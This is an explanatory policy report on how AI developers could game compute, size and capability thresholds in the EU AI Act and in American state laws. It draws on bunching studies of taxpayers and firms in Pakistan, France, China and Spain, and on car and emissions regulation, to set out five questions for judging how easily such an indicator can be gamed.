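# How AI developers can game compute, size and capability thresholds

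## Which thresholds exist and what crossing them costs

A threshold in AI regulation is a number that determines which duties a developer has. The European Union and some American states use thresholds for training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model, and impose duties such as safety testing and incident reporting on developers of models above them. Other rules use a model's size, its score on a test or its developer's revenue. Regulators like thresholds because they are easy to apply and, in the case of compute, because a developer can estimate the figure before training a model. But, as in tax and company law, a threshold also gives a developer near it a reason to stay on the side with fewer duties, whether or not its model is any safer there.

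A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. During training the model works through text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. All of this takes arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. For a model that uses every parameter on every token, the standard approximation is:

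training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, lists the same figure.

A sparse model, or mixture of experts, sends each token through only some of its parameters, so its compute depends on the active parameters rather than the total. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the teacher's compute. A developer that releases open weights publishes the model's parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or modify the model.

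### The lines in European law

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model loosely, by its "significant generality". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give companies a criterion that is easier to check. The model must have been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Training a one-billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens takes roughly that much compute, by the formula above. The Commission chose compute because it combines model size and data size in one figure, but it acknowledges that this figure is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

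This lower threshold has exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not covered if transcription is all it does well, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is covered if, exceptionally, it performs competently across a wide range of tasks. The Commission has also already raised the threshold once from its draft value, after a consultation in spring 2025. It had decided that the smaller models among its examples came from academic and non-profit groups and did not represent the models the Act should cover.

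The upper threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and therefore carries "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware. Below the threshold, a free and open-source licence can excuse a provider from most of the documentation duties. That exemption ends above it, so crossing the threshold adds more duties for open-source providers than for closed developers, who already had the documentation duties.

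A provider may argue in its notification that the model lacks such capabilities. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so an unsuccessful challenge does not delay them. A developer who stops at 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP avoids the presumption, but the Commission can still designate the model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

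Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one-third of the original model's training compute. According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier who neither knows nor can estimate that compute uses a fallback threshold of one-third of 10^25 FLOP if the original carries systemic risk, or one-third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. The new provider ordinarily documents only its own changes and data, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, someone who modifies a systemic-risk model this heavily takes on all the systemic-risk duties. For Llama 3.1 405B, one-third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than Epoch AI's estimates for several models trained from scratch. The fallback threshold for a systemic-risk model, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is only about a quarter of that, so a modifier who cannot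 find out the original's compute may face a much stricter test than one who can.

All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026 by evaluating models, restricting their market access and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

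The 10^25 threshold appears unchanged after more than a year of pressure to raise it. Article 51 of the Act, in the copy at ai-act-law.eu, obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, which it can do by delegated act, without new legislation. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published by the regulatory news service MLex, reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. The trade group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained to Euronews (2025) that the package did not raise an "outdated compute threshold".

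A review of the threshold was then among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April Bertuzzi (2026) found that the Commission had still not committed to an update, with tens of models expected to pass the threshold within months. Lobbying of this kind is an alternative to gaming, because a developer that dislikes which side of a threshold its model falls on can try to get the threshold moved instead of changing the model.

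### The American lines

California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires every developer above the threshold to publish a transparency report when it releases a model and to report critical safety incidents. Developers whose revenue also exceeds a set amount must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, has a similar design. Illinois's SB 315 is a third state measure aimed at frontier developers.

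The 10^26 figure entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule the Commerce Department has since abandoned, also used 10^26.

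| Rule and status | Indicator and line | Duties that begin there | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (applies since August 2025) | Training compute above 10^23 FLOP, plus ability to generate language, or images or video from text; indicative only | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training content | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
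| EU AI Act, systemic risk (applies since August 2025) | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP; a presumption the provider can contest | Notification within two weeks, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity; open-source exemptions end | As above |
| EU AI Act, modified models (Commission guidelines) | Compute of the modification above one-third of the original's | Provider duties for the modification only; all systemic-risk duties if the original carries systemic risk | As above |
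| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Training compute above 10^26 operations; a revenue test for the heavier duties | Transparency report at release, incident reports; for large developers also a published risk framework | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | Training compute above 10^26 operations, with a revenue test | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
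| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Training compute above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological sequence models | Reports to the federal government on training, security of the weights and safety tests | None in the order itself |

### Why a line tempts, and what it costs to cross

Whatever the duties are, they arrive all at once. Suppose that without any rule a developer would train a model with compute C, somewhat above the threshold T. Let V be what a model is worth to the developer after the cost of training it, and F the cost of the duties. Stopping at T pays whenever

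V(C) − V(T) < F

Just above the threshold, the left-hand side is close to zero because a model with two per cent less compute is nearly the same model, so even a small F is enough reason to stop at T. Far above the threshold, stopping at T would mean giving up a noticeably better product, so the developer pays F and carries on. The incentive to stop at T therefore applies only within a band above the threshold, and the band widens as F grows. Economists call this kind of threshold a notch. A charge that rose smoothly with compute would discourage large models a little everywhere, but it would give developers no reason to stop at one particular number.

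So much depends on the size of F, and the published figures for it are poor. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite two earlier estimates for the AI Act: up to €400,000 to bring some systems and models into compliance, and up to 17% on top of development costs. Both are upper limits, and neither separates the duties that begin at 10^25 FLOP from the rest of the Act, most of which concerns other things, such as hiring software and medical devices.

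The two figures also differ widely when applied to a frontier model. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, 17% of it is about $5 million, more than ten times the other estimate. A percentage is also a poor way to measure a notch, because it grows with the project, while a notch depends on the part of the cost that starts at the threshold.

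On either figure, the paperwork costs little compared with the training run, which would make the band narrow. The rest of F is harder to estimate: launch delays, disclosure of information the company would rather keep private, and exposure to fines. A provider of general-purpose models with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to 3% of it, or €300 million. Yew and colleagues give the maximum as 7% or €35 million, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) makes clear that this ceiling applies only to prohibited practices such as social scoring. A company acting in good faith should expect to pay far less than the maximum, though its lawyers will not treat the risk as zero.

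F is probably also lower for a developer that already has a model over the threshold, because it employs evaluators and has a procedure for incident reports. If so, the temptation to stay under the threshold is strongest for firms about to cross it for the first time, which in 2026 means second-tier developers rather than OpenAI or Google. The French and German concern for local firms is consistent with this.

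### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it believes fall below but cannot confidently rule out. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and gives a range that extends down to 5 × 10^25. The other 23 models with numerical estimates fall between the European threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26. The list stops at models from mid-2025, so the number above each threshold is almost certainly higher now.

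These numbers are less certain than they look. Developers often publish too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. When it tried this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for both Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro is 1.6 × 10^25, so if either is too high by that factor, the true figure is below the 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI has no estimate for eight of the 33 models, but judges that they must have taken more than 10^25 because they perform so well and their developers have so much hardware.

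Forecasters expect the number of models above compute thresholds to rise steeply. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI had already counted at least 324 models above 10^23 in May 2025. Epoch AI's projections treat a base model and its later refinements, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, as one model, so a regulator that counted each released version would get higher totals.

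This kind of growth changes which developers are near a threshold. When the 10^25 FLOP threshold was new, only a few of the richest laboratories were close to it, and they were on course to far exceed it. As training gets cheaper, more developers, including mid-sized ones, will be close enough to the threshold to benefit from staying just under it.

### Avoidance, evasion and "avoision"

A developer whose model ends up below a threshold may have done nothing wrong. Suppose a company plans a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, decides that the model is not worth the duties, and trains a smaller and weaker one instead. This is lawful avoidance, and although the model gets less oversight, it is also less capable. Training the larger model and giving the Commission a false figure, or never notifying it, would be unlawful evasion.

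Yew and colleagues borrow the word "avoision" from legal scholarship to describe conduct that complies with the letter of a law, runs against its intent, and brings the firm some economic benefit. In one of their historical examples, the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, and seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals instead. The resulting plants had similar qualities but did not legally count as genetically modified.

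Their taxonomy sorts such moves by what the firm is trying to escape. A firm may try to avoid the AI Act entirely, for instance by adding a human reviewer to an automated system so that it no longer looks autonomous, even though people tend to over-rely on a machine's recommendations. It may use an exemption, such as those for open-source models or scientific research, and the precedent here is Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year in the name of research. Or it may accept that the Act applies and aim for a category with lighter duties. Keeping a model under 10^25 FLOP would be an example of this.

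The intent test is hard to apply to compute. The 10^25 FLOP threshold is meant to cover models that match the most advanced ones. A developer with better algorithms might build such a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would want those algorithms even without the AI Act, because compute is expensive. Outsiders can't observe the developer's motive, so they can't tell whether this is avoision, and the risk is the same either way. The Commission can designate models below the threshold based on their capabilities, which avoids the need to judge intent.

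Yew and colleagues reported in June 2025 that there was little documentation of avoision in response to the Act, and they relied on precedents from other fields instead. This is weak evidence that firms weren't gaming the thresholds, because the duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun to apply and fines were more than a year away, so firms had little reason to try. Later documented cases are also hard to find. But developers seldom publish their compute, and an observer who can estimate it only to within a factor of two cannot tell whether a developer deliberately kept a model below the threshold or was never going to reach it.

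## How bunching is measured, and what taxpayers and firms do at thresholds

A single AI model just under a compute threshold is weak evidence of its developer's motives. Tax economists have the same difficulty with a taxpayer who declares an income just under a bracket limit, because she may simply have earned that much. They therefore look at all taxpayers together. If the limit had no effect, about as many people would be just above it as just below. An excess of people just below it means that some of them are responding to the limit, even if nobody can tell which ones. Economists call this pattern bunching, and since about 2010 they have used it to study what taxpayers and firms do at many kinds of threshold.

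### Measuring the pile and the gap

To measure bunching, an economist sorts records of every taxpayer or firm near the threshold into narrow bins by income or size and plots the number in each bin. She then marks off a window around the threshold, wide enough to hold everyone who might have moved because of it, and fits a smooth curve to the bins outside the window. Extending the curve through the window gives an estimate of how many taxpayers or firms each bin would hold if the threshold did not exist. The excess is the surplus of real counts over this estimate on the favourable side of the threshold, and the gap is the shortfall on the other side.

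Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, write the curve as

count in bin j = β₀ + β₁d_j + β₂d_j² + … + β_p d_j^p + γ_j + error

Here d_j is the value of the indicator in bin j, and the β terms make up the smooth curve. The term γ_j exists only for bins inside the window and measures how far bin j lies from the curve. Because every bin in the window has its own γ, those bins do not affect the fitted curve. Chen and colleagues choose the window so that the excess and the gap are equal, since a firm that has left one side of the threshold should appear on the other.

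Suppose that each employee a firm hires beyond 49 adds €20,000 a year to its profit until the firm reaches its best size, and that hiring the 50th triggers duties costing €100,000 a year. A firm whose best size is 53 would gain 4 × €20,000 = €80,000 a year by growing from 49 to 53, which is less than the duties cost, so it stays at 49. Firms whose best size is 50, 51 or 52 also stay at 49. For a firm whose best size is 54, the gain equals the cost, and firms with a best size of 55 or more profit from growing.

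Suppose the smooth curve gives 100 firms at 49 employees, but there are actually 160. The excess is 60 firms, or 60% of the normal number. If the curve also gives about 100 firms at each size from 50 to 53, then 400 firms had a reason to stay at 49 and only 60 did. The other 340 make less money than they would with 49 employees. Some may not know about the rule, and others may have hired before they understood it. Economists call such obstacles frictions and have found them to be large.

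### Notches and kinks

In an income tax with ordinary brackets, someone who earns one euro over the limit pays the higher rate only on that euro. This creates a kink, where earning more becomes less rewarding but nobody ends up poorer by crossing the limit. At a notch, the whole tax bill jumps. Kleven (2016), in a review of the field, describes a kink as a sudden change in the slope of a person's options and a notch as a sudden change in their level. A levy on each FLOP above 10^25 would create a kink rather than a notch.

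Take a tax of 10% on the whole of an income up to 100,000, and of 12% on the whole of any income above that. A person who earns exactly 100,000 keeps 90,000. If she earns slightly more, she owes about 2,000 extra, and she has to reach 102,273 before she again has 90,000 to spend. Everyone in between works more than she would at 100,000 and takes home less. For a threshold income z*, a lower rate t and an increase in the rate of Δt, the width of this range is

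(Δt × z*) / (1 − t − Δt)

Economists call the range just above a notch the dominated range, because anyone in it would be better off moving down to the threshold, whatever their taste for work or leisure. Without frictions it would be empty, so the number of people in it measures frictions. A kink has no such range. If few people bunch at a kink, they may care little about the tax, or they may care but not have noticed it, and the plot looks the same either way.

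In practice, kinks produce little bunching. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, examined the kinks in the American income tax and found bunching at only two places, the income at which people start to owe tax and the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low earners that grows with their earnings up to that point. Only the self-employed bunched at the credit's kink. Employers report their employees' wages to the tax authority, whereas self-employed people largely report their own income. Saez found that a simple model of tax evasion could account for the pattern, so some of the bunching may have come from people misreporting their income rather than changing their hours.

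A real response to a threshold changes the thing itself, as when a person works less or a developer trains a smaller model, while a reporting response changes only the description. The two look identical in a plot of declared values.

### Pakistan: strong incentives and many who ignore them

Pakistan's income tax had notches like the one in the example above, because each bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, used these notches to separate people's willingness to respond from the frictions that stop them. The figures here come from an earlier draft, Kleven and Waseem (2012), *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, which covers everyone who filed a personal income tax return between 2006 and 2008.

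Self-employed people bunched sharply below every notch and left a gap above it, and wage earners did the same in smaller numbers. About 90% of the wage earners in the dominated ranges did not respond to the notch, nor did 50% to 80% of the self-employed. Without frictions, bunching would therefore be about ten times larger among wage earners and two to five times larger among the self-employed. People with experience of filing returns were less likely to end up in a dominated range, while those who had made the mistake before were more likely to make it again. Kleven and Waseem attribute much of this to inattention and poor knowledge of the tax.

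Applying these percentages to AI developers would be risky. A company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run has lawyers who know where the thresholds are, so inattention should keep a far smaller share of such companies from responding to them than it did of Pakistani wage earners. There are also few such companies.

Kleven and Waseem also estimated how sensitive people's income is to tax in general. For the self-employed, the elasticity was about 0.1 to 0.3, which means that a 10% cut in the share they keep of each extra rupee would lower their income by only 1% to 3%. Bunching was large despite these small responses because earning slightly more than a notch threshold raises the tax bill sharply. So a developer could stop just short of a threshold without being especially keen to avoid regulation.

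A 2008 tax reform allowed a direct comparison of notches and kinks. Wage earners could now choose between the old tax schedule and a new one, and for anyone who chose the lower tax bill, each notch became two kinks. The bunching at the old notches disappeared. Some of the new kinks had a little bunching, but not enough to be statistically significant.

To find out how much of the wage earners' response was real, Kleven and Waseem compared the bunching in taxable income with the bunching in wages as employers reported them, which employees can't easily falsify. They found that about two-thirds of the response was real. They also found a notch that depended on how income was classified. The law taxed a person with both wages and self-employment income as a wage earner if self-employment brought in less than half of the total, and as self-employed, at substantially higher rates, if it brought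 in more. People bunched just under one half by moving income from one category to the other, which can leave total income unchanged.

### France: firms that stayed small on paper

French firms take on new obligations when they reach 50 employees, including profit-sharing and a works council, which represents the staff. Tax returns show a spike in the number of firms reporting 49 employees and a drop from 50 onwards. Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, built a model of the economy around this pattern, using data on the whole population of firms from 1995 to 2007. From the shape of the distribution, they estimated that the rules acted like a 2.3% tax on labour. In their main case, where French wages adjust only partly, they estimated a welfare loss of 3.4% of GDP, which falls to 1.3% if wages can adjust fully.

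However, the headcount on a tax return is self-reported. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, checked it against payroll records, in which employers list each employee individually for social security purposes and face heavy fines for errors. When they recalculated each firm's headcount from these records using the same definition as the tax form, the average number of employees at the end of each quarter, the spike at 49 disappeared.

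Firms' declared headcounts and the payroll records disagree at every size. Only 10% to 20% of firms declared the number in the payroll records, so carelessness must explain much of the disagreement. But carelessness would not change abruptly at the threshold, and the share of firms that under-reported rose there from about 50% to 70%. The share leaving out exactly one employee jumped at a true size of 50, the share leaving out two jumped at 51, and the pattern continued at larger sizes, with each omission bringing the declared number to 49. Firms that over-reported showed no such pattern. Askenazy and colleagues found significant under-reporting even among firms with more than 70 employees.

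Under-reporting also helped firms avoid the obligations that start at 50 employees. The share of firms with a works council the following year jumped from around 25% among those that declared 49 employees or fewer to about 60% among those that declared more. When Askenazy and colleagues sorted the same firms by their true full-time-equivalent workforce, which is the basis the law uses, there was practically no jump at 50. Profit-sharing payments also followed the declared number.

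This was possible because hardly anyone outside a firm could calculate its legal headcount. The firm had to work out its full-time-equivalent staff month by month, and the obligations began only after the number had exceeded the threshold for at least 12 months in the previous three years. The number on the tax return measured something slightly different, but it was public, so a trade union looking for firms that lacked a works council had to rely on it. Tax inspectors had no reason to correct it, because no tax depended on it and a wrong figure carried no tax penalty. The same could happen with a compute threshold if the law defines training compute carefully but everyone outside the company depends on a figure that the company publishes.

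Askenazy and colleagues say that their results partly challenge the high estimates of what the rules cost. A firm that reports 49 employees while it keeps hiring has not held back its growth, and the under-reporting firms grew at about the same rate as comparable firms that reported honestly. The spike doesn't prove that the duties are cheap either, because a manager who can misreport with almost no effort or risk will do so to avoid even a trivial burden. The amount of bunching is therefore evidence about the burden only if the observer knows how it was produced.

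### China: ordinary expenses relabelled as research

China's InnoCom programme rewarded companies for exceeding a threshold, whereas the French and Pakistani thresholds rewarded staying below them. It cut the profit tax of firms that spent a large enough share of their revenue on research and development (R&D). Before 2008 the threshold was 5% of sales, and a qualifying firm could pay 15% tax instead of 33%. A reform then lowered the ordinary rate to 25% and set three thresholds: 6% for firms with sales under 50 million yuan, 4% for those between 50 and 200 million, and 3% for those above 200 million.

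Chen and colleagues had tax records for about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year. Small firms bunched at 6%, medium firms at 4% and large firms at 3%, and no group bunched at another group's threshold. Large foreign-owned firms are an especially good test, because they already had low tax rates before the reform and gained little from the programme. They showed no clear bunching then, but bunched at 3% once the reform removed their low rates.

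By the method described above, the programme raised reported R&D in 2011 by about 25% among large firms near the threshold, 17% among medium firms and 10% among small ones. Even so, half of the large firms that might have moved up to the threshold, and nearly 80% of the small ones, did not. To qualify, a firm also had to employ enough graduates, sell enough high-tech products and pass a special audit, so many of these firms probably had good reasons for staying out.

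Chinese accounting rules helped Chen and colleagues estimate how much of the increase was real. The rules count R&D as an administrative expense, alongside items such as office equipment, business travel and managers' salaries. If a firm relabels some of these items as R&D, its other administrative expenses should look unusually low. At the threshold, these other expenses fell abruptly, by 0.8% of sales for large firms, which is about a quarter of the R&D that these firms needed to qualify. Using a fuller model of firms' decisions, they estimated that an average of 24.2% of reported R&D was relabelled.

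Chen and colleagues concede that the drop has other possible explanations. Some firms may have shifted money from administration to research, and others may have started counting research they had always done. In either case, the true share of relabelling would be lower.

A firm could also have raised its ratio of R&D to sales by understating its sales, but Chen and colleagues found no evidence of this. Firms did not overstate their sales to get into a larger size group with a lower threshold either. Sales are harder to fake because the authorities keep the invoices between a firm and its business partners under China's value-added tax. Managers also like to report high sales because others judge them by that figure. Firms instead manipulated their reported R&D spending, which depended on their own classification.

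In the model, a firm that tries to reach the threshold usually does more real R&D than before and covers the remaining distance by relabelling, because a smaller lie is less likely to be punished. An AI developer might similarly make a training run somewhat smaller and then settle a doubtful accounting question in its own favour. So even if an observer finds that the AI model really did get smaller, its developer may also have miscounted.

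Chen and colleagues also argue in favour of notches. When firms can easily relabel other spending as research, a threshold may buy more real research per yuan than a tax credit on every yuan spent, because inspectors can concentrate on the few firms that claim to be over it. This depends on firms having to apply for the favourable treatment and undergo an audit. With AI thresholds, developers benefit from being below the line, and they do not have to notify the Commission that a model falls short of 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission would have to search for the models it most needs to check.

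### Spain: avoiding the inspectors

In Spain, firms that report more than €6 million in revenue mainly face closer monitoring by the tax authorities. A Large Taxpayers Unit oversees these firms and puts more resources into verifying their transactions. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that firms bunch just below the threshold to avoid this monitoring. An earlier version of the paper, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, used the financial statements of almost every Spanish firm.

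The bunching was stronger in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail. A paper trail makes false reporting harder only if someone reads it. Extra inspectors add more to the chance of finding something when there are plenty of invoices to compare, so firms in these sectors have more to gain by keeping them away.

A firm that understates its revenue to get below €6 million escapes the unit most likely to discover the understatement. A compute threshold that decides which developers must submit to evaluation has the same weakness, unless someone also checks the developers who claim to be under it. If evaluators become better at finding problems, developers near the threshold will have more reason to avoid evaluation.

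### Why nobody can yet run this test on AI models

Even with good tax data, bunching estimates are less reliable than the plots suggest. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) points out that real bunching is spread out and that there are always people in the dominated range, whereas in theory everyone who responds to a notch lands exactly on the threshold and the dominated range is empty. The economist therefore has to decide where the bunching ends and the ordinary distribution begins. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2023) shows that some estimates of how strongly people respond depend heavily on unstated assumptions about how people differ. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2018) found that the standard method overestimated bunching among charities, because it ignores how an organisation's size this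 year depends on its size last year.

Bunching is much harder to measure among AI models. Kleven and Waseem warn that surveys often contain too much measurement error to show bunching at all, which is why they insist on administrative records. Outside estimates of training compute are even less precise. With the average error that Epoch AI found in its benchmark-based method, a model trained with 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP could appear to have used anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1 × 10^25. Errors that large would hide a cluster of models just under the threshold. Only a few dozen models are known in that region, whereas Chen and colleagues had 1.2 million yearly records of firms. The distribution also shifts every year as developers' budgets grow, which makes it hard to say what it would look like without the threshold.

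A regulator that held developers' own compute records might be able to measure bunching in a few years, once there are hundreds of models near a threshold. As in the French case, though, the figures would be self-reported, so the regulator could see whether declared values pile up below the threshold, but not whether the models are actually smaller.

### Five questions for judging an indicator

Until then, the tax and firm-size studies are useful mainly as evidence of how people respond to a threshold, and under what conditions. An indicator's gameability is how easily a developer can get a favourable reading without lowering the risk the indicator stands for. Five questions help to estimate gameability before any data on AI models exist.

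1. How large is the jump in burden? In Pakistan the bunching disappeared when kinks replaced the notches, so a regulator can weaken the temptation by phasing duties in. As the Spanish firms' behaviour suggests, the burden includes scrutiny as well as paperwork, and an estimate of compliance costs that leaves out what inspectors might find will be too low.

2. How precisely can a developer place itself? An employee can seldom choose her salary to the last rupee, and a Chinese firm can't know in January exactly what its sales will be in December. Training compute is much easier to control, because a developer can work it out in advance and stop the run at a chosen point. A score on a capability test is harder to aim at, since the developer learns it only after training at least part of the model.

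3. What does moving cost in real capability? In the example of the firm with 49 employees, each employee it did without cost it €20,000. If a lower reading always meant a proportionately weaker model, gaming would be expensive, and a developer that stayed below the threshold would at least have built something less capable. The danger is an indicator that a developer can push down while keeping most of the ability.

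4. Can the report change while the model does not? French firms left employees off a form, and Chinese firms moved expenses to another column. The opportunities are greatest where the indicator depends on a classification that the company makes for itself, such as which computations belong to "training" or which test results represent the model.

5. Can an outsider check? The best checks came from records that someone else also holds or that the company needs to get right for another purpose, as with invoices and payrolls. Some AI laws also use revenue, for which such records already exist. But somebody has to use them. The French payroll data were there for years while works councils continued to depend on the declared headcount. With cars and factory emissions a regulator can measure the thing itself, though that has not put an end to gaming either.

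Pakistan taxes companies on their profits but sets a minimum tax based on turnover. Turnover is a poor basis for a tax because firms owe it whether or not they make a profit, but it is harder to hide than profit. Understating profit saves a firm money only until the turnover tax takes over. Waseem's doctoral thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, reports large bunching by companies around that point, where they had little reason to be unless they were understating profit, and estimates that taxing turnover reduces evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income. A government that can't verify the quantity it cares about may do better with a cruder one that it can verify. AI regulators face a similar choice between setting thresholds by what a model can do and by how much computation went into it.

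## What environmental rules and chip export limits show about gaming

Carmakers and city governments have gamed environmental thresholds even though regulators can measure pollution directly, with exhaust probes and rooftop monitors. Some redesigned a product, and others distorted the measurement. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has also redesigned products to fit American export rules, which is the closest precedent for what a model developer might do.

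### Cars built around a line

The United States charges a Gas Guzzler Tax on inefficient new cars. A carmaker owes nothing on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or better, $1,000 on one just below that, and more at each further step down, up to $7,700. Cars rated at 22.4 and 22.5 burn almost the same amount of fuel, but only the first is taxed. A jump like this is called a notch. The fuel-economy label on new cars also has notches because it rounds ratings to whole numbers, so a car rated at 29.5 is listed as 30. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that carmakers adjusted their ratings precisely enough to just qualify for better treatment under both the tax and the label.

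The label carries no tax for the carmaker and only affects how buyers see the car, but carmakers still responded to it. An AI developer might similarly want to keep its model out of a category called "systemic risk" even if complying with the duties cost little.

This kind of gaming does little harm, since a car that gains a tenth of a mile per gallon to cross a threshold is at least slightly more efficient. Japan's rules had a worse side effect because they set a fuel-economy target for each weight class, with easier targets for heavier cars. Under the older of two sets of rules, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just under 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car at 1,520 kg, so a carmaker could get a much easier target by adding a little weight.

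Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used the bunching method to examine every new vehicle model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. There were 3.75 times as many models at 1,520 kg as the smooth curve predicted, and 8.5 times as many at the 2,020 kg cut-off. They estimated that carmakers had made 10% of the models on offer (not 10% of cars sold) heavier, by an average of 110 kg. High (2018), in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*, also gives the 10% and 110 kg figures for the published version of the study.

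When the government moved the cut-offs in 2009, the clusters moved to the new ones, so it is unlikely that carmakers had favoured the earlier weights for some engineering reason. The estimate of the added weight is conservative, because Ito and Sallee assumed that no car had moved up by more than one weight class.

The extra weight worked against the purpose of the rules, since heavier cars use more fuel. Heavier cars are also more dangerous to other people on the road, and Ito and Sallee estimate the resulting loss at roughly $1 billion a year. They call weight a secondary attribute, a characteristic that determines how strictly the rules treat a product but isn't what the regulator wants to change. Training compute has the same role in the AI Act, where the concern is what a model can do.

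Regulators use secondary attributes for a reason. A single target for all cars would cost the makers of large cars far more to meet, and a target that varies with weight evens out the burden. Ito and Sallee worked out how strong an incentive is worth attaching to such a rule. In a simplified case, where the target falls steadily with weight and carmakers can trade compliance credits, the best subsidy for fuel economy is

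best subsidy = benefit to society / (1 − slope × added weight)

The slope is the change in the target for each extra kilogram, which is negative. The added weight is the number of kilograms carmakers add for each unit of fuel economy they gain. If the target falls by 0.01 km per litre for each kilogram, and carmakers add 50 kg for each km per litre of improvement, the denominator is 1.5 and the best subsidy is two-thirds of the benefit. If carmakers responded only by adding weight, the best subsidy would be zero. Applied loosely to AI, this suggests that the more easily developers can change an indicator without reducing risk, the less a regulator gains by attaching heavy duties to it.

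### Factories that agree to a cap

Regulators sometimes want companies to stay below a threshold. Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant that could emit 100 tons a year of a regulated air pollutant generally counts as a major source and needs a detailed operating permit. For hazardous pollutants, the threshold is 10 tons a year of any one or 25 tons of several combined. The thresholds apply to the plant's potential to emit, which is the amount it would release running at full capacity all year.

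A boiler that emits 30 pounds an hour would emit about 131 tons if it ran for all 8,760 hours of the year, so it is a major source even if its owner uses it only in winter. But the owner can accept a legally binding limit of 6,000 hours a year, which lowers its potential emissions to 90 tons. Regulators call a plant with such a limit a synthetic minor source.

This arrangement differs from the Japanese weight classes because the plant can't lawfully emit more than 90 tons, and emissions are what the regulator cares about. The owner also has to keep records, and breaking the limit is a violation even if no one can show that the extra emissions did harm. An inspector must be able to check the limit, so a permit that said only "less than 100 tons a year" would be nearly useless. If the permit limits operating hours, the inspector can read a log. In 2021 the inspector general of the Environmental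 Protection Agency (EPA) found that the agency did too little to make sure permits met this standard.

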